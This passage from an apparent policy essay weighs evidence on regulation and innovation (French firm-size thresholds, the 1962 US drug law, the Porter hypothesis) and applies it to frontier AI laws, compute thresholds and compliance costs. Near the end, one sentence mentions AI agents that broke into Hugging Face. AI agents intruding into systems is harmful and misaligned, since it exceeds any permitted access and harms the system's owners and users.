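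This research gives reason to worry about the EU AI Act's effect on the small firms it will regulate from December 2027, such as the maker of a recruitment tool. It is less relevant to frontier developers, because the GDPR could apply to a student whose app collected email addresses, while most of SB 53's duties start at $500 million in annual revenue.

### French firms that stay small

A size threshold protects small firms, but it also gives them a reason to stay small. French employers take on many extra duties when they reach 50 employees. For example, they must create a health and safety committee and a works council with a budget of at least 0.3 percent of payroll.

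In *The Impact of Regulation on Innovation*, Aghion, Bergeaud and Van Reenen used patents and other records from French firms to study whether the duties that begin at 50 employees discourage invention. Khodr's summary in *Regulation and Innovation* gives the sample as 182,347 firms. The share of firms that innovate drops sharply just below the 50-employee threshold.

Firms of that size might differ from others in ways unrelated to the rules, so the researchers also examined how firms responded when demand for their exports rose for reasons outside their control. Firms usually innovated more. Those just below the threshold increased their innovation much less, apparently because growth would have brought them under the extra rules.

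Aghion and colleagues estimate that the rules act like a 2.6 percent tax on profits and reduce innovation across the economy by 5.7 percent. That would lower annual growth from 1.7 percent to 1.6 percent, a small difference that becomes large over decades.

They also found that the rules discouraged only incremental inventions. This makes sense because a small improvement may not be worth the cost of crossing the threshold, while a breakthrough still is. However, they cite an earlier study across several countries which found that employment protection reduced radical innovation but not incremental innovation. The total effect on French firms is therefore better established than the claim that the rules don't discourage breakthroughs.

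AI developers can also stay below a threshold. A company planning to train its largest model with 1.1 × 10^26 FLOP could cut the run to 9 × 10^25 and avoid SB 53, much as a French firm might stop hiring at 49 employees. A company that wants the best model in the world cannot do this for long, but one slightly behind has a stronger temptation because it might settle for a slightly weaker model. Lawmakers could reduce the temptation by phasing duties in, so that no single step adds much burden.

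### Drug approval after 1962

The strongest evidence that safety rules can slow invention comes from medicine. From 1938, American drug companies had to show that a new drug was safe, and they could sell it if the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) did not object within a fixed period. In 1962 Congress also required proof that each new drug worked, gave the FDA control over clinical testing, and removed the time limit on its decisions.

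Peltzman (1973), in *An Evaluation of Consumer Protection Legislation*, counted drugs containing a chemical that nobody had sold before. Companies introduced an average of 41.5 a year from 1951 to 1962, and 16.1 a year from 1963 to 1970. To estimate how many they would have introduced without the 1962 law, Peltzman used the relationship between the number of new drugs and the size of the market up to that year. This predicted about 41 a year afterwards, so he attributed the entire decline to the law. He concluded that patients lost far more from the missing drugs than they saved by avoiding useless ones, and that the net loss was equivalent to a 5 to 10 percent tax on drug purchases. The calculation did not include any gains in safety.

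Grabowski, Vernon and Thomas, in *Estimating the Effects of Regulation on Innovation*, objected that Peltzman's model attributed the effects of other changes to the law. Companies might already have made the easier discoveries, safety testing had become more sophisticated and expensive, and doctors were more cautious after the thalidomide disaster, in which a drug caused severe birth defects.

Britain offered a way to separate them. British companies faced the same scientific difficulties and Britain had been directly affected by thalidomide, but it did not require formal proof that drugs worked until 1971. Between 1960–61 and 1966–70, the number of new drugs per dollar of research fell by a factor of 5.94 in the United States and 2.83 in Britain. If the British decline shows what would have happened anyway, the American law multiplied the cost of a new drug by about

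$$\frac{5.94}{2.83} \approx 2.1.$$

In a fuller analysis, Grabowski and colleagues put the figure between 1.8 and 2.3, which accounts for more than a third of the rise in cost. They had British data for only two years before 1962, but they chose assumptions meant to understate the law's effect. The law was probably expensive, as Peltzman argued, though he was probably wrong to blame it for everything.

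The length of the approval process also matters for AI. The FDA's average approval time rose from 7 months in 1962 to 27 months after 1967. Leading AI companies are rarely more than a few months apart, so an extra 20 months would put a regulated company far behind. Faster approval can benefit the public too. *Peltzman Revisited* finds that the accelerated approval of vaccines in 2020 had "unprecedented net benefits".

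No frontier AI law in force requires permission before release. The closest proposals would let the US government block or suspend dangerous models. Congress could avoid repeating the mistake it made in 1962 by holding officials to firm deadlines, as the FRONTIER Act does, and by limiting the power to severe dangers. Regulators also do not need to judge whether a chatbot is useful before it goes on sale.

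The same history supports the warning that accidents bring harsher rules. Senator Estes Kefauver had been holding hearings since 1959 about expensive drugs that did not work well, but Peltzman doubts that Congress would have passed the law without thalidomide. The FDA had already kept thalidomide off the American market under the old law, although companies had given it to some doctors for experiments. A safety scandal led to a law aimed largely at effectiveness because that reform was already under discussion. This is one case, but it suggests that AI companies should care which bills are pending in Congress when a serious accident happens.

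### Rules that encourage invention

Some economists think regulation can make companies more inventive. According to the *Porter hypothesis*, named after the economist Michael Porter, a well-designed rule pushes companies to find better methods they would otherwise have overlooked. For instance, a factory that has to pay for its pollution has more reason to invent a cleaner process.

Most of the evidence is about environmental regulation. *Revisiting the Porter hypothesis* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) combined the results of 58 papers and found that such regulation generally had a positive effect on green innovation. But companies may produce more green inventions by moving engineers from other projects, so the total number of inventions may not rise. Jia and colleagues cite a 1997 study that found little evidence of a link between an industry's compliance costs and its total patent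 applications.

Under a narrower version of the hypothesis, flexible rules encourage more innovation than prescriptive ones, but the evidence conflicts. Herzer (2025), in *Environmental Policy and Environmental R&D in the Private Sector*, describes studies in which non-market policies, which include emission limits, were associated with more green patents. Market-based policies such as taxes had no significant effect or were associated with fewer. A law that lets AI developers choose their methods will not necessarily lead them to invent better safeguards.

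Early rules for AI would most likely change what companies research. A law that requires developers to monitor their agents should lead to better monitoring tools, and might take some researchers away from making models more capable. Moving effort towards safety is much of the reason for passing such a law, though opponents could call it a loss of innovation.

### What the rules on AI cost

Frazier gives no figures for what frontier laws cost companies, but a simple calculation shows how much company size matters. It assumes that the required tests, reports and audits cost $10 million a year. The two larger companies below only just meet the spending thresholds for the FRONTIER Act's top and middle tiers, which count AI spending over three years.

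| Company | AI spending per year | Compliance cost as a share of spending |
|---|---|---|
| Top tier | $3.3 billion | 0.3% |
| Middle tier | $333 million | 3% |
| Small start-up | $5 million | 200% |

The cost would ruin the start-up, which is why lawmakers exempt such companies from most or all of the duties. It would barely affect the largest developers. Even if it were ten times higher, it would be only 3 percent of the top company's spending.

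The middle company is the hardest case because it could qualify with only $17 million in annual revenue, and $10 million is 60 percent of that. Its investors can probably afford it, since they are already paying for $333 million of AI spending, but it would leave less money for research. A company with one model would probably pay less than a company with ten, so the table somewhat exaggerates the burden on smaller developers.

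The extra cost of a law is also lower than the total cost of complying with it. The leading developers already had safety frameworks before SB 53 took effect, so they would have paid for much of this work anyway. Time may matter more to them than money, because a few senior researchers may be the only people who can answer a regulator's questions, and the company cannot easily hire more of them.

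Because Newsom vetoed SB 1047, nobody can directly check the predictions about it, but SB 53 allows a partial check. OpenAI had warned that a patchwork of state laws would drive companies away. The state laws turned out to be similar, and by 2026 OpenAI was asking California to strengthen SB 53, which it would be unlikely to do if it found the law crippling.

This is weak evidence about SB 1047, which would have forbidden developers to release models that posed an unreasonable risk. SB 53 has no such prohibition, so Howard's prediction that SB 1047 would stop developers from publishing the weights of powerful models remains untested. SB 53's effect on progress will also be hard to measure, because the law covers nearly all the leading American developers and leaves few similar companies to compare them with.

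The EU's experience is not much more informative yet. The European Commission has been able to fine model developers only since August 2026. Companies that launch a product later in Europe than elsewhere may be responding to the AI Act, the GDPR or competition law, so a late launch alone does not show that the Act caused the delay. The postponement of the Act's high-risk duties is clearer evidence against early rules, because legislators set the deadlines before the technical standards existed.

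### How a compute threshold ages

A compute threshold goes out of date as algorithms improve. Suppose a model needs 10^26 FLOP to reach some dangerous level of ability, and lawmakers set the threshold there. If better algorithms cut the compute needed by two-thirds each year, developers could soon build equally dangerous models that fall below the threshold. This rate is only an illustration, but any steady improvement would eventually have that result.

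| Years after the law passes | Compute needed for the same ability |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1 × 10^26 FLOP |
| 1 | 3.3 × 10^25 FLOP |
| 2 | 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP |
| 3 | 3.7 × 10^24 FLOP |

After a year, a developer can build an equally dangerous model with a third of the compute that the law looks for. A lower threshold delays the problem without solving it. At this rate, a threshold of 10^25 FLOP, like the EU's, would go on covering such models for

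$$\frac{\log 10}{\log 3} \approx 2.1 \text{ years}.$$

Another tenfold cut would be needed about every two years, and each cut would bring many more companies under the law. It would then lose the advantage of covering only a few large developers.

More models cross the fixed threshold each year, so it covers large models that have become ordinary. It also misses small models that have become dangerous.

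These errors call for opposite corrections. To cover only the handful of most advanced models, lawmakers need to raise the threshold as the industry grows. To cover every model with a particular dangerous ability, they need to lower it as algorithms improve. No single number can do both, so lawmakers have to make clear in the law which aim they are pursuing. The FRONTIER Act lets officials raise its threshold but not lower it, which works for the first aim but not the second.

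Letting a state agency change the threshold, as SB 1047 would have done, solves part of the problem because it is faster than passing a new statute. But an adjustable threshold makes planning harder, because a company might start a training run that the law doesn't cover and find that it does before the run ends. Regulators can deal with this by announcing changes well in advance and applying them only to new runs.

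Adjusting the training threshold does little to account for computation at the time of use. A threshold of 10^26 FLOP would have to fall by a factor of 100 to cover the hypothetical 10^24 FLOP model described earlier, which becomes far more capable with extra computation during use. The lower threshold would also cover many models that nobody runs that way. The amount of computation a model uses after training depends on its users and their budgets, which the developer may not know when training ends.

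Regulators need the power here to consider factors other than compute. The EU already has this power, and King's proposal to use dangerous-capability tests would do something similar. Tests go out of date too, so officials would have to keep replacing them.

Frazier recommends *sunset clauses*, under which a law expires unless legislators renew it. These clauses would force legislators to look at the evidence and would remove rules that nobody would choose again. But a good rule would also expire if a divided legislature failed to act in time. A better clause for a safety law would require a review by a fixed date and keep the rule in force until legislators replaced it.

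### If institutions set the pace

All of this assumes that better models quickly change the world. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) think that people and organisations will slow AI's effects more than limits on its capability will. They expect models to keep improving quickly and consider AI a transformative technology. Two of them had earlier compared it to electricity and the internet in *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute.

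In medicine, AI may well speed up the discovery of drugs, but clinical trials still take years. Suppose discovery takes four years and trials take eight. If AI cuts discovery to one year, a drug reaches patients after nine years instead of twelve. A rule that delays the AI model by two months would add two months to the nine years, while halving the trials would save four years.

If this is right, modest duties on developers harm the public less than their opponents fear, and people who care about innovation should give at least as much attention to the rules on drug trials. Kapoor and colleagues ask, for example, what prevents researchers from doing more of the testing by computer. They criticise people who defend existing institutions for their own sake, and mention resistance to self-driving cars that are safer than human drivers. They also disagree with those who rely mainly on slowing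 AI down to keep society safe. They expect highly capable models to remain widely available, so they want society to become more resilient to misuse and accidents, and they call this resilience the most neglected defence.

Slow institutions may delay many of AI's benefits without delaying some of its worst uses. A new medicine has to pass through trials, regulators and hospitals, but the agents that broke into Hugging Face did not need anyone's approval. Slow institutions may also be slow to build defences. These are reasons to want both resilience and duties on developers.

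AI research may be another exception, since a company that uses its models to build better ones can do most of the work without waiting for outside institutions. Kapoor and colleagues take this possibility seriously, but they see a growing gap between AI's performance on tasks with easily checked answers and on open-ended ones. In their first tests, expert reviewers clearly rejected the research papers that leading AI agents produced. If models remain much weaker at open-ended research, each generation will help less in building the next, and a month's delay will set developers back by little more than a month. If models improve at it, short delays will set developers back further, but the case for checking each model before it helps build the next will also be stronger.
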